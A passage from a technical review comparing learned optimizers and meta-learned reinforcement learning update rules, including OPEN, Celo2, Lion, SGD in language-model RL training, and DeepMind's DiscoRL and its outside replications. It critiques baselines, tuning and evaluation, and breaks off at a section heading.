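| OPEN | 138 | 87 | 94 | 137 | 453 |
| VeLO | 190 | 135 | 145 | 185 | 581 |

Training took 30% to 64% longer with OPEN than with Adam, and 74% to 155% longer with VeLO. The return comparisons gave every optimizer the same number of environment steps, not the same training time. In a fast simulator, a user could spend the time Adam saves on longer training or more tuning. On a physical robot or in a slow simulator, collecting experience takes most of the time, and the optimizer accounts for little of it.

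Memory could be a bigger obstacle for large models. Adam stores two running averages per parameter. OPEN stores 14 numbers per parameter: six running averages and eight values in its recurrent memory. This matters little for an agent with two layers of 64 units, but a model with a billion parameters would need to store 14 billion extra numbers.

### Celo2 and the edge of the sweep

Moudgil and colleagues used less compute in February 2026. They meta-trained Celo2 for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Its network has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs only the pattern of the update. A fixed procedure then normalises the update, and the user chooses the learning rate, as with Adam. Moudgil and colleagues argue that leaving out the learning rate makes Celo2 transfer better, because the network doesn't have to learn a schedule that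 suits every task. The full version of Celo2 still uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, for one-dimensional parameters such as biases, so it only partly replaces Adam.

The Celo2 paper reports tests with PPO on Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders, with five runs per game. The paper calls these Atari games, but they are probably the miniature MinAtar versions, because the settings match those that Goldie and colleagues used for MinAtar, including 64 parallel environments and two hidden layers of 64 units. Celo2, whose update rule was learned entirely from tiny images, performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO levelled off at a much lower return.

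The comparison is probably biased in Celo2's favor, however. AdamW differs from Adam in how it shrinks weights, and weight shrinking was switched off here, so the baseline was effectively plain Adam. Moudgil and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 for both optimizers. In all three games, AdamW did best at 0.001, the highest rate tested, while Celo2's best rates were all inside the range. Goldie and colleagues tested higher rates in a similar set-up and found that 0.003 worked best for Asterix and 0.007 for Space Invaders. A wider search would therefore probably have improved AdamW's results on those two games.

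Moudgil and colleagues consider their baseline near-optimal because it closely matches earlier published results. They note that Celo2 was meta-trained only on image classification and that some of its settings may not suit reinforcement learning. Even if they are right about the baseline, Celo2 only matches AdamW, and the normalisation procedure makes training take about 1.3 times as long, varying by task. They did not include OPEN in the comparison, so it is unclear whether a low-compute general optimizer can match one built for reinforcement learning.

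Other work in 2026 has focused on supervised learning. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) improved Celo2's meta-training by restarting inner runs from late, difficult stages and having the network imitate a hand-designed optimizer at first. The improved version beat a well-tuned AdamW on image classification and language modelling, but the hand-designed optimizer Muon did best on the largest language model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say that hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice.

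### Lion under PPO

Lion avoids the extra computation because it is a short formula. Researchers at Google found it by evolving small programs and published it in 2023. It moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction given by the sign of an average of recent gradients. It needs less memory than Adam and was slightly faster in Goldie and colleagues' timings.

Lion's results with PPO are weaker. Kegreisz (2025), in *Ano*, compared several optimizers on five full Atari games, using a standard PPO program and 10 million agent steps. He divided each score by the best that any optimizer achieved on that game, after shifting one game's scores to make them positive, and averaged over the games. With default settings, Lion scored 63.8 and Adam 92.4. Lion was behind on all five games, with the largest gap on Battle Zone (1,420 points against 7,656). Without Battle Zone, the averages are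 still about 76 for Lion and 93 for Adam.

With tuned settings, the scores were 65.1 and 90.5. Kegreisz tuned these settings on simulated robots with a different algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, then used them for PPO on Atari. Adam scored slightly worse with them than with its defaults, so the results are weak evidence of what Lion could achieve if tuned for PPO. When Goldie and colleagues tuned Lion for each MinAtar game, it matched OPEN on Space Invaders, but its combined score was no higher than Adam's.

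Kegreisz was also promoting his own hand-designed optimizer, Ano, which came first with 94.5 at default settings and 98.7 after tuning. His interest in Ano is a reason for caution about its lead, but it matters less for the gap between Lion and Adam, since both were rivals to Ano.

### Plain gradient descent in language-model training

Reinforcement learning is now also a standard stage in training language models, where the usual optimizer is AdamW. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, replaced it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result. They trained three models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For most experiments they used GRPO, a relative of PPO that judges each answer against other answers to the same question and so needs no value network. They also tried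 two intermediate optimizers: RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum, and SGD with momentum, which lacks Adam's separate scaling of each parameter. The table shows average scores on six tests, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens:

| Model | Limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
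| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD has a higher average than AdamW in five of the six rows, but many of the differences are tiny. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either test raises the average by 0.56 points, which is more than SGD's lead in three of the rows. SGD had a clearer advantage on programming tasks, where its first attempts scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The two optimizers were comparable when PPO replaced GRPO. In a longer run of 500 steps, SGD trailed by 0.6 and 1.5 points. SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, but it reduced peak memory by 15.7 GB on the smallest model.

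Mukherjee and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which concerns momentum. In supervised training, the running average of past gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the current gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007, so the average carried almost no information about the next step. RMSProp fits this explanation, since it drops momentum and scored above AdamW in every row.

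Their other explanation is that there is little variation between parameters for Adam's scaling to correct. The standard deviation of typical gradient size across parameters was 22 times smaller than in supervised training. This is weaker evidence, because the gradients were smaller overall and Adam's scaling depends on relative differences. If every gradient shrank by a factor of 22, the standard deviation would too, but Adam would take the same steps.

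The finding suggests that learned optimizers have little to gain in final score on such tasks. If removing both of Adam's main components hardly changes the result, the optimizer is probably not what limits these models. Any gain would also have to justify the memory a learned optimizer uses beyond that of SGD, which stores no running averages. A learned optimizer might still do better than the four in the table, because none of them uses the extra information that OPEN has, such as progress through training or the dormancy of neurons. The result also does not carry over to small agents trained from scratch. Language models start reinforcement learning with most of their abilities in place, and SGD changed fewer than one parameter in 200. A small agent has to learn everything during the run, and on Asterix the choice between OPEN and Adam changed the score by a factor of two.

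## DiscoRL: a whole update rule learned at large scale

Learnt Policy Optimisation and OPEN each replace only one part of PPO training. DiscoRL, which a team at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, replaces much more. In place of PPO's clipped objective, it uses a neural network that takes an agent's recent experience as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and most of its predictions. Adam still turns the resulting gradients into parameter changes, so DiscoRL is an alternative to PPO but not to Adam.

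### Learned Policy Gradient, the 2020 precursor

Several of the same researchers had tried the idea on a small scale five years earlier. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a search could find a complete update rule without starting from the value function V, which earlier meta-learned rules had borrowed from existing algorithms. They called the resulting rule Learned Policy Gradient.

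DiscoRL's agents have two outputs. One is the policy, and the other is a vector y of 30 non-negative numbers for each state that add up to 1. The researchers did not decide what y should predict. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, turns each stretch of 20 steps of experience into instructions for changing both outputs. For every step, it receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor (which sets how much less a later reward counts), the probability of the action taken, and y for the current and next states. It reads the steps backwards, so by the time it reaches an action, it has already processed the later steps needed to judge whether that action was good.

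For each step the LSTM returns a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent's parameters θ then move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

A positive π̂ makes the action more likely, and a negative one less likely. If π̂ equaled the advantage A, this first term would be the ordinary policy gradient. The second term moves y towards its target, and α_y sets how strongly.

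At the start of the search, y has no use. It affects behaviour only if the LSTM learns to use the next state's y when it sets the targets for the current state. Algorithms with value functions are designed to improve an earlier prediction with a later one in this way, which is called bootstrapping. In DiscoRL, the search had to discover both the prediction and how to use it. Because the LSTM never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

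The search used 15 toy environments. Ten were grid worlds in which the agent collects objects, and five were chains of choices in which the first choice determines the final reward. It ran 960 agents in parallel and computed meta-gradients through five agent updates at a time. This was unstable, so Oh and his co-authors added penalties against overconfident policies and predictions and against large values of π̂ and ŷ. They also let the search choose a learning rate for each environment, because a single rate would have led to contradictory changes to the rule.

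On the toy environments, Learned Policy Gradient mostly beat advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard hand-designed method. A version that learned only the policy update and took its values from a conventional value function did much worse and did not clearly beat A2C, so the learned predictions mattered. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true state values from these predictions, y, and it was almost as accurate as the conventional method. The network could also recover values for shorter time horizons, so y was close to a value function but held more information than a single conventional value.

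The transfer to Atari was only partly successful. After meta-training on toy environments alone, the rule trained agents that outscored humans on 14 of the 57 games, but it performed worse than A2C overall. It beat A2C on a few games such as Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and settled on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge. The researchers also used Atari results, from Breakout and Boxing, to choose the final rule and its settings, and for the Atari runs they subtracted a baseline from π̂, a common hand-designed technique that helped slightly. Still, the agents outscored humans on more games as the researchers added toy environments to the search, and this was the main reason to try again with harder environments.

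### What a DiscoRL agent predicts

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave the *Nature* article the title *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their agents have five outputs:

| Output | Meaning | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| π(s) | Probability of each action | Discovered rule |
| y(s), a vector for each state | None in advance | Discovered rule |
| z(s, a), a vector for each state and action | None in advance | Discovered rule |
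| q(s, a) | Expected return after the action | Retrace, a hand-designed method |
| p(s, a) | The agent's own policy one step later | The agent's policy at the next state |

The vector z is the main addition to the 2020 design. With y alone, a prediction can describe how promising a state is, much as V does, and adding z lets the search also invent predictions that differ between actions, as Q does. The vectors are also much larger. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), which tested the released rule on small environments, gives their size as 600 numbers, compared with 30 in Learned Policy Gradient.

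### From experience to targets

The discovered rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. It again contains an LSTM that reads a short stretch of experience backwards. Its inputs are the agent's outputs at each step, the rewards and the ends of episodes. For each step it returns three targets, π̂, ŷ and ẑ. π̂ gives a target probability for every action, whereas Learned Policy Gradient returned a single number for the action taken.

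A second recurrent network in the released rule keeps a memory from one update to the next throughout the agent's training, so the rule can treat the same experience differently early and late in training. The time-aware version of Learnt Policy Optimisation can do this too, but it takes the fraction of training completed as an input.

The agent then changes its parameters to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_q + L_p + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \text{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y_\theta) + \text{KL}(\hat z\,\|\,z_\theta)\big],$$

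where KL is the KL divergence, and L_q and L_p are the losses for q and p. Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence of the policy from its target is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = 0.04. The gradient with respect to each action's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is the current probability minus the target, or −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The next step therefore raises the first score, leaves the second alone and lowers the third. Once the policy matches its target, the gradient is zero.

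So the target limits each update, as clipping does in PPO. PPO applies the same limit to every sample, while the meta-network can set a small change in one state and a large one in another. In the example, reaching the target would lower the third action's ratio to 0.5, far below the 0.8 at which PPO would stop lowering it.

Bootstrapping is again possible because the target for one step can depend on the predictions at later steps. To check whether the discovered rule bootstraps, the DeepMind team altered the later predictions and found that the earlier targets changed strongly. The team also found that y and z often spike shortly before a large reward or another important event, and that they carry information about how random the policy will be in the near future. These predictions depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate do, which suggests that they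 add something to the usual pair, although nobody has a formula for them. No one has yet reduced DiscoRL to two lines, as Lu and colleagues did with their drift network.

### The meta-gradient

Lu and colleagues and Goldie and colleagues searched with evolution strategies. DiscoRL uses meta-gradients, which are practical for a rule with far more weights because they give a direction for every weight at once. If η stands for the weights of the meta-network and J for the agent's expected return, the calculation is

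$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big].$$

The first factor measures how each weight of the rule affects the agent parameters that the rule has just produced. The second is an ordinary policy gradient, which measures how each agent parameter affects the return. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 would have left a certain parameter 0.002 higher, and that the return rises by 50 per unit of that parameter. Then the first factor is 0.2, the second is 50, and their product is 10, so raising the weight by 0.01 should add about 0.1 to the return through this parameter. The gradient for the weight is the sum of these products over all the parameters.

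To get the first factor, the program has to differentiate through the agent's own updates. DiscoRL does this for 20 updates at a time, four times as many as Learned Policy Gradient. Each update already contains a gradient, so the program computes gradients of gradients, which takes a lot of memory. Members of the team developed a more efficient way to order this calculation. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cuts memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25%.

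Agents in DiscoRL's search trained for between 20 and 200 million steps, so twenty updates are still a small part of an agent's training. The search can therefore miss rules whose advantage appears only late in training, as OPEN's advantage often did.

A rule that starts out random can also ruin the agents it trains, and gradient sizes differ greatly between games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) followed DiscoRL's procedure on a small scale and describes how it handles these differences. The procedure clips each agent's meta-gradient to a maximum length of 1, passes it through that agent's own copy of Adam, and updates the meta-network with the average of the results. This keeps one game with very large gradients from dominating the update. The search also replaces agents when they reach their allotted number of steps. These lifetimes vary, so the meta-network always has to train both new and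 experienced agents.

DiscoRL therefore uses Adam both to train every agent and to search for the update rule. The team did not try to replace it in either role.

### What people still designed

DiscoRL's update rule is not entirely learned, because the action values q come from Retrace, a hand-designed method published in 2016. Retrace starts from the agent's current estimate and corrects it using the differences between what the agent predicted at each later step and what it got. DiscoRL's agents learn partly from stored experience that an older version of the policy collected, so Retrace gives less weight to differences that came after actions the current policy is less likely to take than the older one was. Each action's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, capped at 1. If the current policy is half as likely to take an action,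 everything that followed it counts half as much.

The network outputs the value as probabilities over 601 bins rather than as a single number. In the released version, the bins stand for the whole numbers from −300 to 300 on a compressed scale. A return x becomes sgn(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x on that scale, so a target of 99 becomes 9.099, and the network learns to put about 90% of the probability on bin 9 and 10% on bin 10. People invented this encoding too, to handle games whose rewards differ by orders of magnitude.

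The meta-network receives q along with the agent's other outputs, so DiscoRL is less radical than its precursor, which had no access to a value function and had to build its own. People also designed the auxiliary prediction p, the agent's network and the recipe for the search, and chose KL divergence as the loss. The search found how to turn the meta-network's inputs into targets for the policy and for the two free vectors. That is still a larger share of the algorithm than in Learnt Policy Optimisation, where the search shaped one penalty.

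### Results on six benchmarks

The team reported results for two rules, Disco57 and Disco103. The search for Disco57 ran 128 agents on the 57 Atari games. The search for Disco103 ran 206 agents on those games plus the 16 ProcGen games and DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. After each search, the researchers froze the rule and used it to train new agents from random weights.

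The table gives the main results as *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article, reports them:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 | Held out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | IQM of 13.86, above earlier published rules | About the same | Neither |
| ProcGen | Above earlier published methods | Higher than Disco57 | Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Below Disco103 | Higher than Disco57 | Disco57 |
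| Crafter | Competitive | Human level | Both |
| NetHack | Third place on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Higher than Disco57 | Both |
| Sokoban | Below Disco103 | Close to MuZero, the best published method | Both |

The Atari scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. An IQM of 13.86 means that, averaged over the middle half of all runs, agents scored almost 14 times as far above random play as the human did. The comparison included MuZero, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Disco57 does no planning, and the team reports that it also needed less running time than MuZero.

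The Atari score is the most quoted result and the least informative about generalisation, because Disco57 was tested on the same 57 games used in the search. The agents were new, but the rule had already been trained at length on every game. Hand-designed rules are also fitted to these games to some extent, since researchers have developed algorithms on Atari for more than a decade and kept what worked there. However, they did this through a limited number of human trials, while the meta-gradient adjusted every weight of Disco57 for the return on exactly these games. The score is therefore good evidence that the search can optimise a rule for the games it is given, but weak evidence of how that rule would perform on a new task.

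ProcGen is better evidence because Disco57 was never trained on it and its levels change at random. The rule still beat the published methods, including PPO and MuZero. NetHack differs more from Atari, since its screen is made of text symbols and its games are very long. Agents trained with the rule came third in a NetHack competition ranking without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that entrants can use to guide an agent.

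On Crafter, the game that Craftax-Classic copies, Disco57 was competitive and Disco103 reached human level. These results are less impressive if the agents had a lot of experience, because plain PPO comes close to the maximum return on Craftax-Classic when it has plenty.

In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Disco103 came close to the performance of MuZero, which plans explicitly. None of the 103 training environments is a Sokoban puzzle, so this result is one of the stronger signs that the learned rule is general.

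### More environments, and the grid-world ablation

Disco103 scored higher than Disco57 on every benchmark except Atari. The DeepMind team takes this as evidence that the search improves with more, and more varied, environments. The gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban support that conclusion, since neither rule was trained on them. The gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 do not, because both were in Disco103's training set and higher scores there are to be expected. The search for Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computing as the search for Disco57 (2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 for 64), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the environments and how much from the extra computing.

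In a separate experiment, rules discovered using more environments scored higher on ProcGen. Learned Policy Gradient showed a similar trend in 2020, and together these results make the team's claim plausible, at least over the range they tried.

Oh and colleagues also reran the search with one thing changed at a time and tested the resulting rules on Atari. In the most informative of these ablations, they replaced the Atari games used in the search with 57 grid-world tasks of the kind used in 2020. The method and the number of tasks stayed the same, but the resulting rule performed poorly. This shows that the larger meta-network and extra outputs were not enough to explain the progress since Learned Policy Gradient, and that the search also needed demanding environments.

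It is less clear why Atari was the better training set. Atari was also the test, so the full version was tested on familiar games and the grid-world version on unfamiliar ones, which must explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would have tested both rules on a benchmark that neither was trained on, such as Crafter. If the grid-world rule had failed there too, that would be strong evidence that the complexity of the training tasks itself matters. That would be a problem for most university groups, which can only afford to meta-train on toy tasks.

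The search also produced weaker rules when it left out the free predictions y and z, the value function q or the auxiliary prediction p, or when it used smaller agents. The drop in performance without y and z supports the claim that the search had discovered useful predictions. But the drop without q means that a value function designed by people still contributes to the best machine-made rule. In 2020 the learned predictions had done better than a conventional value function, but by 2025 the strongest version used both.

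### How the comparison was set up

Most of the rivals' scores came from earlier publications, as is common on Atari because rerunning a single method takes a great deal of computing. The agents therefore differ in more than their update rule. They can also differ in network size, how often they reuse stored experience, and how they process the screen. Oh and colleagues had themselves warned in 2020, when they compared Learned Policy Gradient with published Atari results, that differences in preprocessing and networks ruled out a strict comparison. The 13.86 is likewise the score of a complete agent, and some unknown part of its lead comes from the network and the training set-up.

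The exception is NetHack, where the team trained agents with IMPALA, a hand-designed actor-critic method from 2018, in the same settings as Disco57. IMPALA did much worse. This is the cleanest test in the article because only the update rule differs. However, it covers one game and one competing method, and the shared settings were those of the DiscoRL agent, so IMPALA might have done better with its own.

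Disco57 beat PPO's published score on ProcGen, and the size of its lead over IMPALA makes it likely that the update rule deserves some of the credit. But the team did not rerun PPO with DiscoRL's network or retune it for the comparison, and they did not use PPO in the controlled test on NetHack. The article therefore leaves open the first of the four tests of displacement, which is a win over an equally tuned PPO on held-out environments. A few PPO runs on ProcGen with the same network would have done more to settle this than another Atari result.

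The researchers trained two agents per game on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Atari alone gives 114 runs, and chance differences between games partly cancel out in the overall score, but two runs are too few to say which rule is better on any single game. The IQM also excludes the lowest quarter of runs, so Disco57 could have learned nothing on its 14 worst games without lowering its IQM of 13.86.

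On the held-out benchmarks, the team tried three learning rates and kept the best. Needing only this very light tuning on an unfamiliar game makes the rule convenient to use, but it was not quite ready to run without adjustment. The published PPO score came from a separate tuning process, so nobody can say which method was tuned more.

All six benchmarks have discrete actions, meaning the agent picks from a short list of moves at each step. DiscoRL depends on this more than PPO does, because its meta-network sets a target probability for every action and its agents predict z and q for each action separately. A robot joint that can take any force between two limits has no such list, so the published form of DiscoRL does not apply to the Brax tasks where Learnt Policy Optimisation did well, unless someone divides the forces into steps. Very long lists are also awkward. A language model that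 chooses among 100,000 word fragments would have to output 60 million numbers at every step if it computed a 600-number z for each fragment. PPO's policy update needs only the probability of the action the agent took, and the same few lines of code work for a joystick, a robot leg and a language model.

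## Tests of the released DiscoRL rule by other groups

DeepMind released Disco103's weights and code under an open-source licence, so anyone can train new agents with the rule. Oh and colleagues did not publish the weights for Disco57, the rule behind the well-known Atari score, so outside tests cover only Disco103. Three studies from 2026 tested it. Luo and Gaspard each tested it on single agents, and Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained agents in groups. Disco103 beat PPO in some of these tests and lost to it in others.

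| Study | Tasks | Steps per agent | Agent's network | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | Small grid games, MinAtar | 96,000 to 1.16 million | 512 units per layer, with a small image-processing layer for MinAtar | 8 to 18 |
| Gaspard | Two control tasks, four Atari games | 4 million | Two layers of 64 units | 5 |
| Luo and Li | Games and simulated robots with several agents | Up to 1.05 million | 128 or 512 units per layer for the PPO baseline | 8 or 12 |

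All of these tests are far smaller than DeepMind's Atari runs, which used a large network and 200 million frames per game. None of them repeats a DeepMind experiment.

### Small games against PPO

Disco103's clearest win over PPO came in MinAtar's Breakout. Luo trained 18 agents with each method for 464,000 steps. In one version of the experiment, the agent's actions were reversed halfway through, and in the other nothing changed. The table gives average returns over the middle half of the runs:

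| Method | Just before the reversal | At the end, after the reversal | At the end, with no reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| A2C | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Disco103 learned Breakout faster than this version of PPO in the experiment. Its higher final score is not evidence that it adapts better, because it was already far ahead before the reversal. Compared with agents whose actions stayed the same, Disco103 finished 29% lower and PPO finished 9% lower.

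It shows this only for the beginning of training. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates test problems for automated algorithm discovery, reports a baseline return of about 70 for PPO on Breakout after 10 million training steps, more than twenty times as many as Luo used. Nobody knows which method would be ahead after that much training.

The size of the lead also depends on the measure. In another set of Breakout runs of the same length, Luo counted reward per step instead of reward per game, and Disco103 earned only 4% more than PPO (0.087 against 0.084). The two measures can differ this much because a game of Breakout ends when the agent misses the ball, and a new one starts at once. Disco103's agents seem to have kept the ball in play about twice as long, but PPO's agents lost little time by starting again.

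A further comparison of 240 runs covered Breakout and Freeway, with rewards multiplied by five different factors from 0.01 to 100. Each method had eight runs per case, and performance was again measured by reward per step. Disco103 was not clearly ahead of PPO with Adam in any of the ten cases. PPO was clearly ahead in two, both on Freeway, one of them with the normal rewards. The comparison also included OPEN, the learned optimizer, which never clearly beat Adam and was clearly behind in three cases with enlarged rewards. However, OPEN often overtakes Adam late in training, so short runs put it at a disadvantage.

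PPO had little tuning in any of these tests. Luo fixed its learning rate at 0.0003, its clipping range at 0.2 and its entropy bonus at 0.01. He tried other learning rates in only one game, CatchBig, where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball on a 24 × 24 grid. The default was the best of the four rates there, but a different rate might work better in Breakout.

The amount of new data per update may matter more. Every method collected 29 steps from each of two copies of the game before updating, so PPO had 58 new steps to learn from. By comparison, Goldie and colleagues ran 64 copies in parallel on MinAtar. Disco103 depends less on new data because it also learns from stored experience, in batches of 64 trajectories. Part of its lead may therefore come from reusing data, which several hand-designed methods also do.

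The results on grid games support the suspicion that PPO was poorly set up. On CatchBig, with 12 runs per method, Disco103 scored 0.974 out of 1 and PPO 0.908, but A2C, an older and simpler method, scored 0.970. On the exploration task Deep Sea, at depth 12, Disco103 succeeded in 12 of 15 runs, A2C in 11 and PPO in 2. Because PPO did so much worse than A2C, beating PPO is weak evidence for a new rule.

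Disco103 has a more convincing advantage when the agent gets no signal that a game has ended. With that signal hidden in an 8 × 8 version of Catch, it still scored 0.997, while PPO fell from 0.985 to 0.738 and A2C from 0.996 to almost zero. But DQN did best in Tracking, where a cursor follows a moving target and play isn't divided into separate games. DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015 that learns the value of each action and picks the highest, scored 0.964, compared with 0.731 for Disco103 and 0.131 for PPO.

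### What the rule's memory does

To study the memory that the rule keeps from one update to the next, Luo erased, froze or replaced that memory while the agent went on learning.

On Catch, the memory mainly helps the rule learn from small rewards. With its memory intact, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at every reward multiplier Luo tried, from 0.001 to 1,000. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached that score only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. A2C learned almost nothing at 0.001 or 1,000. A rule that works at any reward scale would save practitioners some adjustment, but Disco103 did not do so on Freeway, where multiplying rewards by 0.01 or 0.1 cut its normalised reward rate by more than 80%.

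Much of the useful information enters the memory early. On CatchBig, agents scored 0.951 when Luo froze the memory after 400 of 20,000 updates, compared with 0.974 when it kept changing and 0.790 when he erased it at every update. In the Breakout experiment with reversed actions, freezing the memory halfway to the reversal made little difference (8.5 with freezing, 8.8 without).

Luo also gave new agents the memory of agents trained at another reward scale. An unsuitable memory did the most damage when the rule could not update it. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, agents given a memory from the opposite extreme scored 0.53 if the rule could revise the memory and 0.02 if Luo restored it after every update. Agents given a memory from the correct scale scored about 0.9 either way.

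In one test of this kind of adaptability, Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came from DQN's large store of old experience. Luo reversed the actions in Catch halfway through 174,000 steps and averaged the scores over the second half. Disco103 scored 0.56 and DQN only 0.05, but DQN was still learning from up to 100,000 stored steps, most of them from before the reversal. DQN scored 0.66 with a store the same size as Disco103's (28,672 steps), and 0.88 with its store emptied at the reversal.

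### GREMLIN and six familiar tasks

Gaspard used Disco103 as a reference for a rule of his own. DeepMind's search needed games that people had designed, and he asked whether random neural networks could supply the games instead. If they could, a search would never run out of training environments.

In each GREMLIN game, the state is a list of 32 numbers and the agent has four actions. A fixed random network computes the next state from the current state and the action. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the output of a second random network, and the other half is a third network's score for the next state. An episode lasts 128 steps. Many such games would be trivial, so Gaspard kept only those in which a variant of DQN clearly beat fixed and repeating sequences of actions. He chose 16 of these and ran DiscoRL's search on them from random weights for 225 million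 steps, which took about 616 GPU-hours.

The search worked, but the rule it found was weak. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with the random starting rule on all 26 test games. On four generated games that Gaspard had held out, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On tasks designed by people, it lost to DQN every time. The table gives the average return of five agents after 4 million steps:

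| Task | Random starting rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard ran only one search, so a second might have produced a better or worse rule. The result is still relevant to the DeepMind team's finding that a search needs demanding environments. His games reward the agent at every step and end quickly, so they offer little practice at planning for a distant reward. GREMLIN's agents needed far longer than DQN's to learn Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must build momentum to swing high enough.

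Disco103 scored higher than DQN on Qbert and Seaquest. Its lead on Qbert was large, though the five agents' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 467 points. Its 52-point lead on Seaquest was well within the variation between agents. Disco103 learned almost nothing on Breakout, even though DeepMind's search had included that game. DQN did better on Acrobot and LunarLander, the only two tasks tested that were new to the rule.

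Some of Gaspard's choices put Disco103 at a disadvantage. On the Atari games, his agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of the screen. He ran Disco103 with a single learning rate of 0.01, whereas DeepMind had tried three on each held-out benchmark. In the final evaluation, DQN played its highest-valued action, while the agents trained with learned rules sampled actions from their policies. The study has no PPO baseline, so it cannot show whether Disco103 would have beaten PPO on these tasks.

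### Several agents and simulated robots

Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams in which the value network can use information from all the agents. They used three simple games, in which agents spread out, chase each other or deceive each other. Disco103 had a lower average return over training than MAPPO in all 24 paired runs, eight per game. It beat a simpler version of PPO, in which each agent learns separately, only in the spreading-out game.

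Results were more mixed on a navigation task in which simulated robots each have to reach a target. After 131,080 steps, Disco103's team return was 1.10 lower than MAPPO's. After eight times as much training it was slightly higher, at 1.83 against 1.74, averaged over 12 runs. But MAPPO's teams got every robot to its target in 95% of episodes, and Disco103's did so in only 68%. The return includes credit for getting closer to the targets, so a team can score well without every robot reaching its target. MAPPO's result would be better for most users.

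Luo and Li also tuned both methods, trying nine combinations of learning rate and entropy bonus and testing the chosen settings on new runs. Tuning barely changed Disco103's results. It raised MAPPO's average return over training by 0.06 in a flocking task and by 0.12 in navigation, although the second gain is uncertain. Comparisons at default settings therefore probably favour Disco103. However, Disco103 also saves work because it needs little tuning.

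In *Overcooked*, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with and Disco103 scored 2.8. With unfamiliar partners, MAPPO scored 3.0 and Disco103 scored 10.0. Luo and Li attribute this reversal to rigid habits in MAPPO's teams, whose agents kept blocking unfamiliar partners. However, both methods did worse with these partners than untrained agents, which scored about 13 with them. Some of the partners could deliver soup without help. Disco103 therefore scored higher than MAPPO because training had reduced its score less, rather than because it had learned to work with unfamiliar partners.

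The robots in these tests move through continuous space, but the agents probably chose from a finite list of actions instead of setting continuous forces, since Luo and Li describe one of their experiments that way. There appears to be no published test of Disco103 on continuous control in Brax or MuJoCo, where PPO is widely used.

### Whether small scale excuses the results

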